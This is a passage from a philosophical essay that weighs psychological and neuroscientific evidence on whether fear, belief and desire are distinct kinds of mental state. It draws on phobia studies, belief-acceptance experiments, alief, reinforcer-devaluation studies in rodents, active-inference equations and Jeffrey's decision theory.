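All these answers assume that the passenger really does judge her flight safe. Reisenzein doubts that people with phobias judge what they fear to be safe. He cites a 1996 study in which Jones, Whitmont and Menzies confronted people with a spider. Those with a phobia thought a bite much more likely than the others did and expected it to do much more harm. A study of fear of heights by Menzies and Clarke had similar results. In other research, many people with a spider phobia believed that a spider might crawl into their clothes if they came close, and many seemed to dread mainly its touch, which they expected to be disgusting. Successful therapy removes the beliefs about danger along with the fear.

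These findings weaken the usual examples. A man who calls spiders harmless, meaning that they don't bite, may still think that one will run up his sleeve, in which case his fear doesn't conflict with what he said. His judgment may also change with the situation. If he judges spiders to be safe when he is at home but not when he faces one, he is inconsistent over time but not at any one moment. The passenger's opinion of flying might change in the same way between the departure lounge and the runway.

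Reisenzein himself does not regard the evidence as conclusive. It shows that fear and beliefs about danger tend to go together, but they would also do so if fear made people overestimate the danger. We should expect this on the perceptual view, since people usually believe what they seem to perceive. The success of therapy does not show whether the fear or the belief changed first. Findings about people with phobias also may not apply to the many others who feel a milder fear on a glass bridge but would bet heavily that it will hold.

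Other experiments seem to show that fear can arise without belief. Researchers present a frightening stimulus very briefly and mask it, so that participants should not be aware of it, and still find signs of fear. Reisenzein answers that some participants may have recognised the stimulus after all, as later work on the masking technique suggests. He also points out that if people can acquire beliefs unconsciously, an emotion that arises unconsciously could still depend on a belief. This second answer makes his theory harder to test, because an experimenter can no longer rule out a belief by showing that the participant was unaware of the stimulus.

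Fear responds to information, but less dependably than most beliefs do. The person who recognises that the snake is harmless calms down within seconds, while someone who dreams that his partner was cruel to him may be angry all morning, though he knows it was a dream. Some beliefs, like Nicole's belief in God, are just as stubborn, so slowness to change does not by itself put fear in a different category. Belief and fear differ more clearly in how far a sincere judgement settles whether a person has them. If the passenger declares, after honest reflection, that the plane is safe, this is normally enough to settle that she *believes* it is safe. The main exceptions are cases like that of the man who says women are men's equals but acts as though they were not, where philosophers disagree about whether to speak of belief or of some other state, such as "alief". The passenger's declaration does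 nothing to settle whether she is afraid, which she can find out only by noticing how she feels and what she is inclined to do as the plane leaves the ground.

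## Whether psychology finds one kind of state behind the word “belief”

People use the word "belief" for the nervous passenger's opinion that her flight is safe, for the pupil's opinion about Pittsburgh and for Nicole's faith in God. Psychologists can test whether these are one kind of state by looking for something they share besides the name. Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The Science of Belief*, compare this search to the discovery of what gold is. People picked out gold by its appearance long before chemists found that all pieces of it have the same underlying nature. For belief, the shared nature would be regularities in how people form, store, revise and use these states.

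Belief is one kind of state if everything people call belief follows the same regularities, and suppositions and daydreams do not. But the word "belief" might cover more than one kind of state, as "jade" covers two minerals that look alike. Or belief might be like debt, in that people can have it without sharing any particular internal state.

### Reading a false statement

Porot and Mandelbaum favour the Spinozan model, in which people automatically accept a statement as they understand it and need effort only to reject it afterwards. The intuitive rival view is that people first understand a new statement and then decide whether to accept it. Daniel Gilbert called this the Cartesian model, after Descartes.

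The two models make different predictions about distracted people. Suppose a distracted woman reads "Corn is the second major export of Angola" and learns that this is false. On the Spinozan model, she has already accepted the statement and may have too little attention left to reject it, so she will tend to remember it as true. Distraction should not make her remember true statements as false, because she does not need to reject them. Gilbert and his colleagues reported this pattern in 1990.

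*Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical* describes a 1993 experiment in which distracted participants read a police report with some details labeled as false. They still recommended longer prison sentences when the false details made the crime look worse, and shorter ones when the false details excused it. This result matters more here than the errors of memory because it suggests that participants reasoned from the false details as they would from anything else they believed.

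Later studies cast doubt on the claim that people accept everything they read. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated one of Gilbert's experiments with statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which participants seemed to treat as false from the start.

Gilbert's results may also reflect guessing. Someone who forgets which statements were false, and guesses "true" whenever she is unsure, will make exactly the errors he found. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* (Nadarevic and Bell, 2024) used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. Its 208 participants saw 60 claims about invented brands, such as a jam supposedly made without additives. All but 12 of the claims had a badge marking them as true or false. The Spinozan model implies that people store only a claim's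 falsity, so they should remember "false" badges better, but the study found no significant difference. Among participants who saw mostly true claims, the estimated chance of remembering the badge on a claim they recognised was 62 per cent for "true" and 66 per cent for "false".

A Spinozan can reply that nobody distracted these participants, and that remembering a green badge is not the same as believing something about jam. A result in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences* is harder for a Spinozan to explain. Distracted people read a correction of a false claim that was new to them. If they had accepted the claim and then failed to reject it, they should have ended up believing it more than people who had never seen it, but they did not. Still, the correction lowered belief only in people who were not distracted, so rejecting a claim does seem to take attention.

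The best evidence for Porot and Mandelbaum's view of how people *use* what they take in comes from *Illusory implications*, which reports three experiments. Some participants saw the statement that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, and later gave higher truth ratings to the statement that the race continued during the world wars. Ratings rose or fell according to what the earlier statements implied, whereas familiarity alone would have raised them all. So participants had apparently drawn inferences from statements they had merely come across.

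Automatic acceptance is therefore probably not a general law of belief. But Porot and Mandelbaum can give it up and still defend a single kind of state, as long as people use the information they do accept as a premise in all sorts of reasoning. This use distinguishes belief from supposition, because people stop reasoning from a supposition once the argument is over.

### Storing and revising beliefs

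Porot and Mandelbaum think that people store beliefs in separate "fragments", and that a new setting can change which fragment is active. Someone may have *P* in one fragment and *if P then Q* in another, and so never conclude that *Q*. This would explain how the pupil could say that Pittsburgh is west of Philadelphia without realising that Philadelphia is east of Pittsburgh.

One piece of evidence is that when people answer a question like "What percentage of the world's roads are in India?" twice, the average of their two guesses tends to be closer to the truth than either guess, especially if some time passes between them. Averaging helps only if the errors are partly independent, which is easier to explain if each guess draws on a different store of information.

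Fragments also make it less clear that a belief is a single item in the head. The walker might have several copies of "the ice is thin", each connected to different memories. But having several copies of a belief would not make belief several kinds of state.

Revision is a harder test of whether belief is one kind of state, because Porot and Mandelbaum describe two patterns. People tend to revise beliefs they don't much care about roughly in proportion to the evidence, as they should according to Bayesian models of probability. But a threat to a belief central to their self-image sets off what Porot and Mandelbaum call the psychological immune system. In one study, people committed to a conspiracy theory about President Kennedy's assassination became more convinced of it after reading evidence on both sides.

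The two patterns of revision can be explained more simply by people's motive to protect some of their beliefs than by two kinds of mental state. A doctor may assess a patient's mole calmly and then find reasons not to worry about an identical mole on her own back. It would be strange to conclude that she has a different kind of mental state about each mole. So the difference in revision is weak evidence that the word "belief" covers two kinds of state.

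Porot and Mandelbaum also cite placebo studies to show that beliefs have wide effects. In one, participants' belief that they were receiving the powerful painkiller remifentanil doubled its effect, and the belief that they were not receiving it eliminated the effect. This is good evidence that what people take to be true affects even how much pain they feel. It is weaker evidence that belief is one kind of state, because the researchers assumed that whatever participants acquired by being told about the drug was a belief. Porot and Mandelbaum also call expectations and attributions "species of belief", and this broad use brings the term closer to the generic sense of "belief" in the answerability claim.

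### The visitor on the glass walkway

A visitor to the Skywalk, a glass platform high above the Grand Canyon, says that it is perfectly safe and would bet on it, but she trembles as she steps out. Tamar Gendler explains cases like this with a state she calls "alief", a cluster of associations that something in the person's surroundings sets off. The visitor believes that the glass will hold, but looking down produces an alief that links the sight of the drop with fear and an urge to get back.

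Gendler draws a similar distinction in cases of implicit bias. The Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. Many people who sincerely hold that the races are equal are quicker to associate bad qualities with black faces than with white ones. In Gendler's view, these people do believe that the races are equal, but they also have racist aliefs.

An alief both registers the drop and prepares the visitor to retreat, but it need not support the no-division claim. A defender of the cognitive-conative dichotomy can treat it as a compound, because its parts are linked by association and associated things can be separated. For example, someone for whom salt brings pepper to mind can lose that association and still think of both.

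Mandelbaum objects that associations are neither true nor false. Associating salt with pepper can't be mistaken in the way that believing there is salt and pepper on the table can. It is then unclear how an alief could contradict anyone's egalitarian opinion, or in what sense it could be racist. Porot and Mandelbaum argue that the attitudes behind implicit bias are ordinary beliefs, because they respond to evidence and logic. A single piece of news, for example that an admired man is a criminal, can reverse an implicit attitude built up over many repetitions. In another experiment, participants learned a rule of the form "If you see a green circle, then X is good." They formed a favourable attitude to X only if the circle then appeared, as they would if they had drawn the conclusion from the rule. If they had merely been associating X with "good", reading the two together should have been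 enough.

These experiments are a serious problem for a purely associative account of implicit bias. They are less clearly relevant to long-standing bias, because Porot and Mandelbaum concede that no one has shown the changes are lasting, although some persisted for two days. The experiments also do little to explain why the visitor keeps trembling even though she has all the evidence of safety she could want.

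Both sides assume that one explanation should cover all such cases. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief*, disagrees, and compares the trembling visitor with a phobic one who also calls the platform safe but refuses to step onto it. In Albahari's view, either a sincere, reasonable judgement or the right pattern of action and emotion is enough for belief. The function of belief is to track how things are and guide action accordingly, whereas aliefs prepare the body to react faster. The first visitor believes only that the platform is safe, and an alief makes her tremble. The phobic visitor has contradictory beliefs, because she judges that the platform is safe but acts throughout as if it were not.

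The evidence that people with phobias overestimate danger fits this verdict. But the two visitors may differ only in how frightened they are. If a friend offered the phobic visitor a thousand pounds, and she stepped out, trembling, she would be behaving just as the first visitor did, yet it would be odd to say that the money had changed her mind about the glass. Alief may well be a real state, but Albahari's contrast doesn't show where the boundary between alief and belief lies.

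### Religious credence and delusion

Neil Van Leeuwen proposes a larger division. He holds that many religious "beliefs" belong with imaginings and assumptions, and calls the attitude religious credence. (It has nothing to do with credence in the sense of a probability.) Porot and Mandelbaum report three contrasts that he draws with factual belief:

- Religious credence depends on the setting. Vezo people in Madagascar spoke as if the dead still had minds after hearing about a burial in an ancestral tomb, but not after hearing about a death from malaria in a hospital.
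- It has little influence on other attitudes. The Itza, who speak a Maya language, say that people sometimes turn into animals, but they don't worry that eating meat might be cannibalism.
- It survives contrary evidence. Members of a doomsday cult typically stay after the predicted day has passed.

Porot and Mandelbaum reply to the last point that factual beliefs, such as opinions about man-made global warming, can be just as stubborn. Their theory of fragments could also explain the other two, if the Vezo and the Itza store religious and practical information separately. To decide between the explanations, one would need to know whether factual beliefs lapse during rituals about as often as religious ones lapse in hospitals. If they do, the theory of fragments is enough, but if only the religious ones lapse, Van Leeuwen has a better case for a second attitude.

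People's choice of words gives him some support. A man might say that he *thinks* the shop shuts at six but *believes* that God hears his prayers, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes a similar use of "believe" in Urdu and Swahili. But "I believe that" can also express doubt, so the phrase seems to indicate how a speaker wants others to take his claim. He could use it that way whether he has one kind of attitude or two.

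Delusions pose a different problem, because they can both resist evidence and fail to guide action. A man with Capgras delusion insists that an impostor has replaced his wife, but he may make no effort to find his real wife. His conviction resists evidence, as faith can, but doesn't guide his actions as a belief should. Some philosophers conclude that delusions are not beliefs, and others that beliefs need not respond to evidence. Albahari argues that at least some delusions are not beliefs, because a judgement counts as a belief only if it belongs to a wider disposition to think rationally. Someone who holds that belief is a single kind of state can reply that the man does believe his wife is gone, but his illness blocks the belief's usual effects. This reply is reasonable if those effects return with treatment. If the conviction never had them, the defender has only assumed that it is a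 belief.

### Thompson's case against new categories

Someone who sincerely says one thing and does another need not have two kinds of belief-like state. He may have inconsistent beliefs and be irrational, or he may keep consistent sets of beliefs in separate parts of his mind. Thompson (2016), in *Believe It or Not*, thinks that Gendler and others have given too little reason to go further and add a new category. Philosophers already distinguish several states in the neighbourhood of belief:

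| State | How a person has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | A conscious act of judging, open to the highest standards of evidence | A juror concludes that the defendant is guilty |
| Explicit belief | She can report it immediately | That cat is black |
| Implicit belief | She could report it in the right circumstances | All races are equal |
| Tacit belief | She would have to infer it first, but the inference is easy | 1,567,885 is an odd number |
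| "Subdoxastic" state | It contributes to her beliefs, but she has no access to it and can't reason from it freely | |

With these categories, one can say that the man who fails the Implicit Association Test *judges* that the races are equal but implicitly believes that they are not, so his case does not require alief. Thompson adds that if every puzzling mismatch between what people say and what they do justified positing a new kind of state, psychologists would soon need many more kinds.

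Thompson is right that a puzzling case alone does not establish a new kind of state. But his defence of belief already relies on four belief-like states, and he needs to explain what makes them one family. Tacit beliefs fit least well, because nothing about the odd number has to be in the person's head until she works it out. They resemble the consequential commitments on Brandom's scorecards more than Fodor's stored sentences. Thompson's table is therefore a better defence of the word "belief" than of the claim that the word names one kind of state.

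### Belief as a pattern of living

Eric Schwitzgebel (2017) rejects the assumption that there must be a hidden fact about which state people are in when what they say conflicts with some of their behavior and reactions. *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* describes Daniel, a graduate student who passionately maintains that low-paid workers deserve as much respect as anyone. He votes accordingly and tips well. But he defers to doctors and engineers without thinking, and he sounds condescending when he tries to be respectful to a waiter. In a shop, it doesn't bother him if a well-dressed man interrupts a shabby one, but the reverse strikes him as rude.

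For Schwitzgebel, to believe something is to have a whole pattern of dispositions to act, react, think and feel as if it were true. Daniel has about half the pattern, so the right answer to "Does he believe it?" is "in some ways yes and in some ways no". We would give the same answer if asked whether a man who is brave at sea but timid at parties is courageous.

Other philosophers would say Daniel believes what he sincerely endorses. Schwitzgebel thinks the facts allow either usage, so the choice should depend on what we want the word for. He prefers to reserve "belief", one of philosophy's most important words, for how people live, and to use "judgement" for what they endorse. His main reason is moral. If endorsing a fine opinion were enough for believing it, Daniel could feel satisfied with himself without looking at how he treats waiters.

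This is a good reason for Daniel to examine his conduct, but it can't settle what psychologists will find. If Porot and Mandelbaum are right that beliefs are stored representations with their own laws, there may be a fact about which ones Daniel has, however useful another definition would be. They also object that a dispositional theory has trouble distinguishing stored beliefs from tacit ones, since a person is equally ready to act on both. Schwitzgebel's position is strongest where the regularities fail. When what people say differs from what they do as widely as it does in Daniel's case, the ordinary word "belief" has no settled use for science to make precise.

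Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, argues that people don't ordinarily use "belief" to mean an inner state. When his niece freely confesses to her mother that she has done something wrong, he explains it by her belief that her mother loves her unconditionally. The explanation fits the confession into a pattern, since she also tells her mother about everything important and feels safe with her. It implies that she would not have confessed without the belief, but it doesn't describe the mechanism that produced her words. Curry finds no experiment showing that people ordinarily think of beliefs as parts of such a mechanism, although many psychologists assume that they do.

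If he is right, ordinary talk of belief could still be true even if scientists found no single state behind the word. Finding such a state also would not show that people had been talking about it all along.

### How people recognise belief in others

If Brandom is right, children should learn about belief from conversation, by following what speakers have claimed and what others then hold them to. Researchers usually test children's understanding of belief by asking them where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was out of the room. Curry reports that most children pass such explicit tests at around four, with some variation between cultures, which fits a skill that depends on conversation. But nonverbal tests suggest that infants under one already keep some track of what others think, which they can't have learned by following arguments. Conversation may teach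 children to reason explicitly about false beliefs, but it probably doesn't give them their first grasp of other minds.

That first grasp may concern knowledge. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee goes after food if a dominant rival can't see it, and holds back if the rival can. Jonathan Phillips and colleagues suggest that an animal can do this by keeping track of what the other *knows*, without being able to represent the other as mistaken. On this view, the idea of belief comes later, as a way of describing people who act as if they knew something but are wrong. A term with that origin could easily cover a variety of states. But the order in which children acquire concepts is weak evidence about the states themselves. Children learn about ice before water vapour, for example, though both are the same substance.

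Adults also seem to use "belief" in more than one sense. Bricker cites research by Buckwalter and colleagues that distinguishes "thin" belief (representing something as true) from "thick" belief, which adds assent or some emotion. Participants were sometimes willing to say that a person knew something without thick belief, but not without thin belief.

Bricker's own argument is based on the different evidence people use to judge belief and confidence. If Lucy can see three bananas on a table, an observer will conclude that she believes there are three without looking at her face, because he relies on what *causes* her belief. To judge how confident she is, he listens for the *effects* of her confidence, especially the pitch of her voice, which tends to fall when she is sure and rise when she is not. People detect emotions in much the same way. Some patients with Parkinson's disease have trouble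 hearing both confidence and emotion in a voice, and people can hear how sure a speaker is even when she speaks in nonsense syllables. Everyday language follows the same division, since Lucy can sound confident, or feel confident in general, but she can't sound or feel "believing".

Bricker explains why emotions call for this second method. If someone spills water on Lucy, she might be annoyed, angry or amused, so an observer has to see or hear her reaction to know which. But the contrast is less sharp in other cases. Anyone who sees the ice crack under the walker will conclude, even before she makes a sound, that she is afraid. Observers also often learn about beliefs from their effects, as her companion does when he sees her keep off the ice. Bricker's evidence shows that confidence usually involves a feeling that people can hear, but it doesn't show that belief and confidence are separate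 states. A single state could have a content that observers infer from what a person sees and a strength that they hear in her voice.

If Bricker is nevertheless right, Porot and Mandelbaum have a problem. The Bayesian models they rely on for ordinary revision describe changes in credence, which would then be a different state from the one that serves as a premise in reasoning. The experiments on how people use information would still favour a common state in the central cases of what people call belief, which counts against the view that nothing inner unites belief. Alief and religious credence suggest, less firmly, that marginal cases involve different states. The best support for the generic reading is how people use the word, which they apply to Daniel's opinions, the Itza's stories and claims about odd numbers that nobody has thought about.

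## Whether brains and choices keep belief and desire apart

Studies of belief alone cannot show whether belief is separate from desire. A better test is to change what an animal wants without changing what it has learned about the world, and see what it does. Psychologists have run such experiments on rats and mice for more than forty years.

### Spoiling the food away from the lever

Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food. It may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or the rewards may only have strengthened its tendency to press whenever it sees the lever, in which case it needs no information about what pressing brings. As long as the food stays attractive, both explanations predict the same behaviour.

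Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two explanations by giving rats an aversion to a food while they could not press a lever for it. Hungry rats first learned to press the lever for one food, and received another food regardless of what they did. Some rats then acquired an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the rest to the free food. When the lever was returned, pressing it produced no food, so no rat could learn during the test that pressing led to a food it now disliked. The rats averse to the food they had worked for still pressed less than the others. A general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference, because the other rats had an equally strong aversion to the free food.

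Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used a gentler method. They trained 27 mice to press a lever for a few drops of a sweet drink, chocolate for some mice and vanilla for others. Training ended with daily sessions in which a press produced the drink only after a varying interval that averaged 30 seconds. One group had two of these sessions and the other had seven. Each mouse then had two ten-minute tests, in which the lever again produced nothing. Before one test, the mouse could drink as much as it liked of its own flavour for 45 minutes, and before the other it could do the same with the flavour it had not been trained on.

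The mice with the shorter training pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for. If flavour made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. The mice with the longer training pressed about equally on both days.

The first group's result suggests that mice store what the lever does separately from how good the drink is. A mouse learned about the lever in training, when it was thirsty and the drink was attractive. It learned nothing more about the lever during the 45 minutes it spent filling up on chocolate in its cage, so if it had stored only something like "pressing is good", that should not have changed. The simpler explanation is that the mouse still had the information that pressing brings chocolate, no longer valued chocolate as much, and combined the two. *Actions and Habits* (2018) describes such behaviour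 in nearly Humean terms, as the product of a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action causes it.

Rats can even do this selectively. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports an experiment in which rats had earned a different food from each of two levers. After eating their fill of one food, they pressed its lever less than the other, even though neither lever was still producing food.

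### Why habits fail the test

The mice with longer training were just as full of chocolate but kept pressing the lever. The usual explanation is that they had formed a habit, so the sight of the lever triggered the pressing directly. If the drink plays no part in producing the movement, a change in its value can't affect the movement.

Manusky and colleagues also reversed the rule. The drink now arrived by itself every 20 seconds, but each press restarted the clock, so a mouse did best by leaving the lever alone. The mice with longer training pressed more than the others and got less to drink. But when the researchers suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier work had linked to habits, such mice again responded to both the value of the drink and the new rule. Long training had apparently added a second way of getting them to press, without destroying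 what they knew or wanted.

A detail in *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* supports this. Rats that had become ill after eating a food went on pressing for it, but they visited the food cup less often. They had registered that the food was no longer worth having, and this affected one of their actions and not the other. (These rats formed the habit quickly because of earlier doses of amphetamine, not because of long training.)

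Long training doesn't always produce a habit either. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues (2025) gave rats 15 sessions with two alternating levers. Rats formed habits when they could earn food every 15 seconds on average, but not when they had to wait 90 seconds. A second experiment cut the total rewards on the 15-second schedule from 1,400 to about 470 and raised the total on the 90-second schedule to about 1,400. Neither group formed habits. So in these two experiments, habits formed only when rewards were both frequent and numerous.

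Habits are awkward for a Humean like Sinhababu, who says that action requires a desire. He can answer that a habitual press, like the walker's slip on the ice, is not an action done for a reason. Habits are less awkward for the cognitive-conative dichotomy, which covers only intentional states. If a habit doesn't represent the drink or anything else, it is not an intentional state.

### The rat that had to taste the sugar again

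The experiments provide less evidence about what kind of state the value is. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier work in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution and were then made ill once by an injection. The next time they had the lever, they pressed as much as before unless they had tasted the sugar again in between. Illness alone had not lowered the value that guided their pressing, because the rats still had to find out, by tasting the sugar, that it was now unpleasant.

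Robert Rescorla got a different result in the 1990s. His rats worked less for the food after a single illness, without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action is to the reward. They taught 16 rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain then pressing a lever, and rewarded them with sugar in one session. Eight rats had the injection immediately afterwards, and the other eight had it six hours later, which earlier experiments had shown was too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the first eight performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again did cut back on the first action.

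So the value of food seems to affect what a rat does in at least two ways, one of which depends on the rat having experienced that value. Someone who thinks that desires are beliefs can welcome this. On her view, the rat has two pieces of information, that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is nasty, and it learns the second by tasting, much as it might learn that a surface is hot. The experiments show that the two can change separately, but not that the second is something other than a belief. A Humean will reply that the mice surely learned nothing new about chocolate by drinking too much of it. His opponent can say they learned that drinking more would do them little good.

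Helm's view is also consistent with the experiments, because it doesn't apply to plain factual beliefs, such as the belief that a lever brings sugar. If a rat comes to value sugar less by feeling how unpleasant it is, that resembles what Helm calls a felt evaluation. The experiments are good evidence that information about means is separate from the value of ends, but they don't test whether valuing is a purely conative state.

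### Goals as predictions

Some neuroscientists try to explain both perception and action with only one kind of state, prediction. On their theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the mismatch, or "prediction error". It can revise the prediction to fit the world, which is perception, or change the world to fit the prediction, which is action. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) illustrates action with a hungry rat pressing a lever. On this account, the rat presses the lever because it expects to press it, and it expects to press it because it expects not to be hungry in the future.

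Suppose that the walker, home from the lake, reaches for a mug of tea. According to the theory:

1. Her hand is at her side, but her brain predicts the sensations of a hand that is holding the mug.
2. Her actual sensations conflict with the prediction.
3. Her brain gives the prediction a high "precision", meaning a large weight, and gives the conflicting sensations a small one. The prediction therefore survives.
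4. Reflexes move her arm until the sensations match.

If the weights at step 3 were reversed, her brain would correct the prediction, and she would perceive that her hand was at her side. So the same prediction can work like a belief or a desire, depending on the weights.

Such a prediction has only one direction of fit at a time, because the weights determine whether a mismatch removes it or leaves it in place. It is therefore not a besire, and Smith's objection to besires doesn't apply to it. In Fodor's terms, it is more like a sentence that moves from the belief box to the desire box than one that is in both.

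### Where preferences enter the equations

"Active inference" is the name for this approach to action, and its models of planning need more than a single weighted prediction. An agent in such a model chooses the plan with the lowest "expected free energy", *G*. In one standard form,

*G*(plan) = Σ *Q*(*o*) × ln[*Q*(*o*) / *P*(*o*)] + ambiguity

Here *o* stands for a possible outcome, and Σ means adding up the results for all outcomes. *Q*(*o*) is how probable the agent thinks the outcome is if she follows the plan. *P*(*o*) is higher the more she prefers the outcome. The sum measures how far her expectations are from her preferences. The ambiguity term is larger the less she could learn about the state of the world from her observations. It is zero for the walker, because she would know at once whether she had fallen into the water.

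Suppose the walker and the diver both think anyone who stays on the bank will certainly stay dry, and anyone who walks out has an even chance of getting wet. The walker's preferences are 0.9 for dry and 0.1 for wet, and the diver's are the reverse.

| | *G* for staying on the bank | *G* for walking out | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | ln(1/0.9) = 0.11 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51 | Stays |
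| Diver | ln(1/0.1) = 2.30 | 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51 | Walks out |

They agree about the ice but act differently because their values of *P* differ. A loud crack would change *Q* for both but needn't change *P* for either. The mice fit the same description, since drinking their fill of chocolate would lower *P* for chocolate without changing their expectation about the lever.

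Like *Q*, *P* is a probability distribution, which is why theorists tend to call preferences a kind of prediction. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes the resulting way of choosing as reasoning backwards, in which the agent assumes she has achieved her goals and works out which actions would most probably have led there.

### Has desire disappeared?

The philosopher Andy Clark and the neuroscientist Karl Friston argue, in a paper with Sander Van de Cruys that Yon and colleagues quote, that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". Both admirers and critics call the resulting picture a "desert landscape" because it no longer contains goals, drives or rewards.

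Yon and colleagues reply that a single prediction can't do both jobs. Precision is zero-sum in these models, so giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the senses. While the walker's brain holds on to the prediction that her hand is on the mug, it should be unable to keep track of where her hand really is. But if something pushes her arm off course, she corrects the movement as she makes it, which requires registering both where her hand is and where she wants it. *Active inference and speech motor control* applies the same objection to speaking, since people monitor and adjust their speech movements as they make them.

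Yon and colleagues also cite addiction, in which some people strongly crave a drug they no longer expect to enjoy. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from reaching, because a predictive theorist can describe two predictions, one that the person will take the drug and another that it will give no pleasure. In the case of reaching, adding a second prediction, about where the hand is now, would bring back the distinction that the theory was supposed to remove. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this could be true of every level.

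Colin Klein raised a different problem in 2018. As Yon and colleagues summarise it, predictions seem unable to motivate anyone unless the brain comes equipped with implausibly many or implausibly specific ones. For example, a rat that has been hungry every day of its life has little reason to predict that it won't be hungry. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, answer that certain predictions, which they call "first priors", have priority over the rest. But a prediction that persists when the facts go against it, and that moves the animal to change the facts, meets Smith's definition of a desire almost word for word, so this reply seems to keep desire under a new name.

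Other defenders of the theory now say openly that it keeps desire. In "Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology", Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer conclude that the theory is compatible with folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires. *Active Inference* (2026) holds that the theory preserves the Humean division between belief and desire, because preferences encode what an agent wants and beliefs encode what it takes to be true.

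This second group is right about the equations for planning, in which *P* and *Q* are different quantities and one can change without the other. Clark could reply that both are probabilities, and that a brain might store and learn them in the same way. That may be true, but Fodor's two boxes also hold sentences of a single inner language, and nobody concludes that he has abolished desire. Abolishing it would take a model in which an agent's preferences could not change unless her view of the facts did, and the mice would be hard to explain with such a model. But *P* and *Q* are separate in the equations because theorists wrote them that way, so the equations are not evidence about the brain.

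### One set of preferences, two minds

*Active Inference* traces unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the agent's model, and never to the rule by which it chooses. An observer who sees only the agent's behaviour still has to work out which of these is responsible. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which Lewis used in his proof about desire and belief, even a perfectly rational person's choices may not settle this.

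Let *C* again be a person's credence and *V* the desirability she gives to a proposition, with zero for anything that is certain. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the ways of replacing both without disturbing any of her preferences:

*C*′(*A*) = *C*(*A*) × (1 + *cV*(*A*))

*V*′(*A*) = *kV*(*A*) / (1 + *cV*(*A*))

Here *k* is any positive number, and it only changes the unit of desirability, like switching from metres to feet. The important number is *c*, which can take any value that keeps 1 + *cV*(*A*) above zero for every proposition *A*.

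Suppose the walker has to cross the lake. In outcome *a* the ice holds, and in outcome *b* it breaks. On the first description, she thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, and *b* is as bad for her as *a* is good. Setting *k* = 1 and *c* = 1/2 gives the second description.

| | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 × (1 + 1/2) = 3/4 |
| Credence in *b* | 1/2 | 1/2 × (1 − 1/2) = 1/4 |
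| Desirability of *a* | 1 | 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3 |
| Desirability of *b* | −1 | −1 / (1 − 1/2) = −2 |
| Desirability of crossing, whatever happens | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1) = 0 | 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × (−2) = 0 |

On both descriptions she ranks *a* first, crossing without knowing the outcome second, and *b* last. But on the first she has no idea whether the ice will hold, while on the second she is fairly sure that it will and dreads its breaking much more. With only two outcomes, many other numbers would give the same ranking. The formulas matter because they preserve both the ranking and Jeffrey's averaging rule however finely one divides the possibilities.

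The strength of her fear would not help an observer choose between the two descriptions, because Reisenzein's product of belief and desire for *b* is −1/2 on both (1/2 × (−1) on the first and 1/4 × (−2) on the second).

One might offer her a bet instead. If she prefers a bet that pays ten pounds if the ice holds to one that pays ten pounds if it breaks, she presumably thinks it more likely to hold. Leonard Savage's decision theory derives a single set of credences in roughly this way, but it has to assume that a prize is worth the same to her whichever event wins it. Jeffrey's theory doesn't assume this, and its formulas adjust the credence and desirability of every proposition, including those about prizes. Broome explains that Savage's approach also requires preferences about gambles that may be impossible, such as one that makes tomorrow's weather depend on the toss of a coin. Jeffrey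 uses only prospects as the person believes them to be, so he has fewer preferences from which to infer her credences.

### What would fix the numbers

Her credences would be settled if her desirabilities had no limit in either direction. If *c* is 1/2, anything with a desirability below −2 receives a negative credence, which makes no sense. Any other positive *c* gives a negative credence to anything bad enough, and any negative *c* does so to anything good enough. Without limits on her desirabilities, only *c* = 0 works, and it leaves every credence unchanged. But nobody could establish from a finite number of choices that her desirabilities have no limits, and Broome admits that it isn't clear what is special about the preferences of people who meet this condition.

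Looking for separate evidence about what she believes is more practical. If she thinks that *a* and *b* are equally likely, the second description is wrong. This one comparison is enough, because only *c* = 0 keeps two outcomes equally likely when they differ in desirability. Her companion could ask her, or listen to how confident she sounds. He could also watch how surprised she is if the ice breaks, since on Reisenzein's theory surprise depends on what she believes, not on what she wants.

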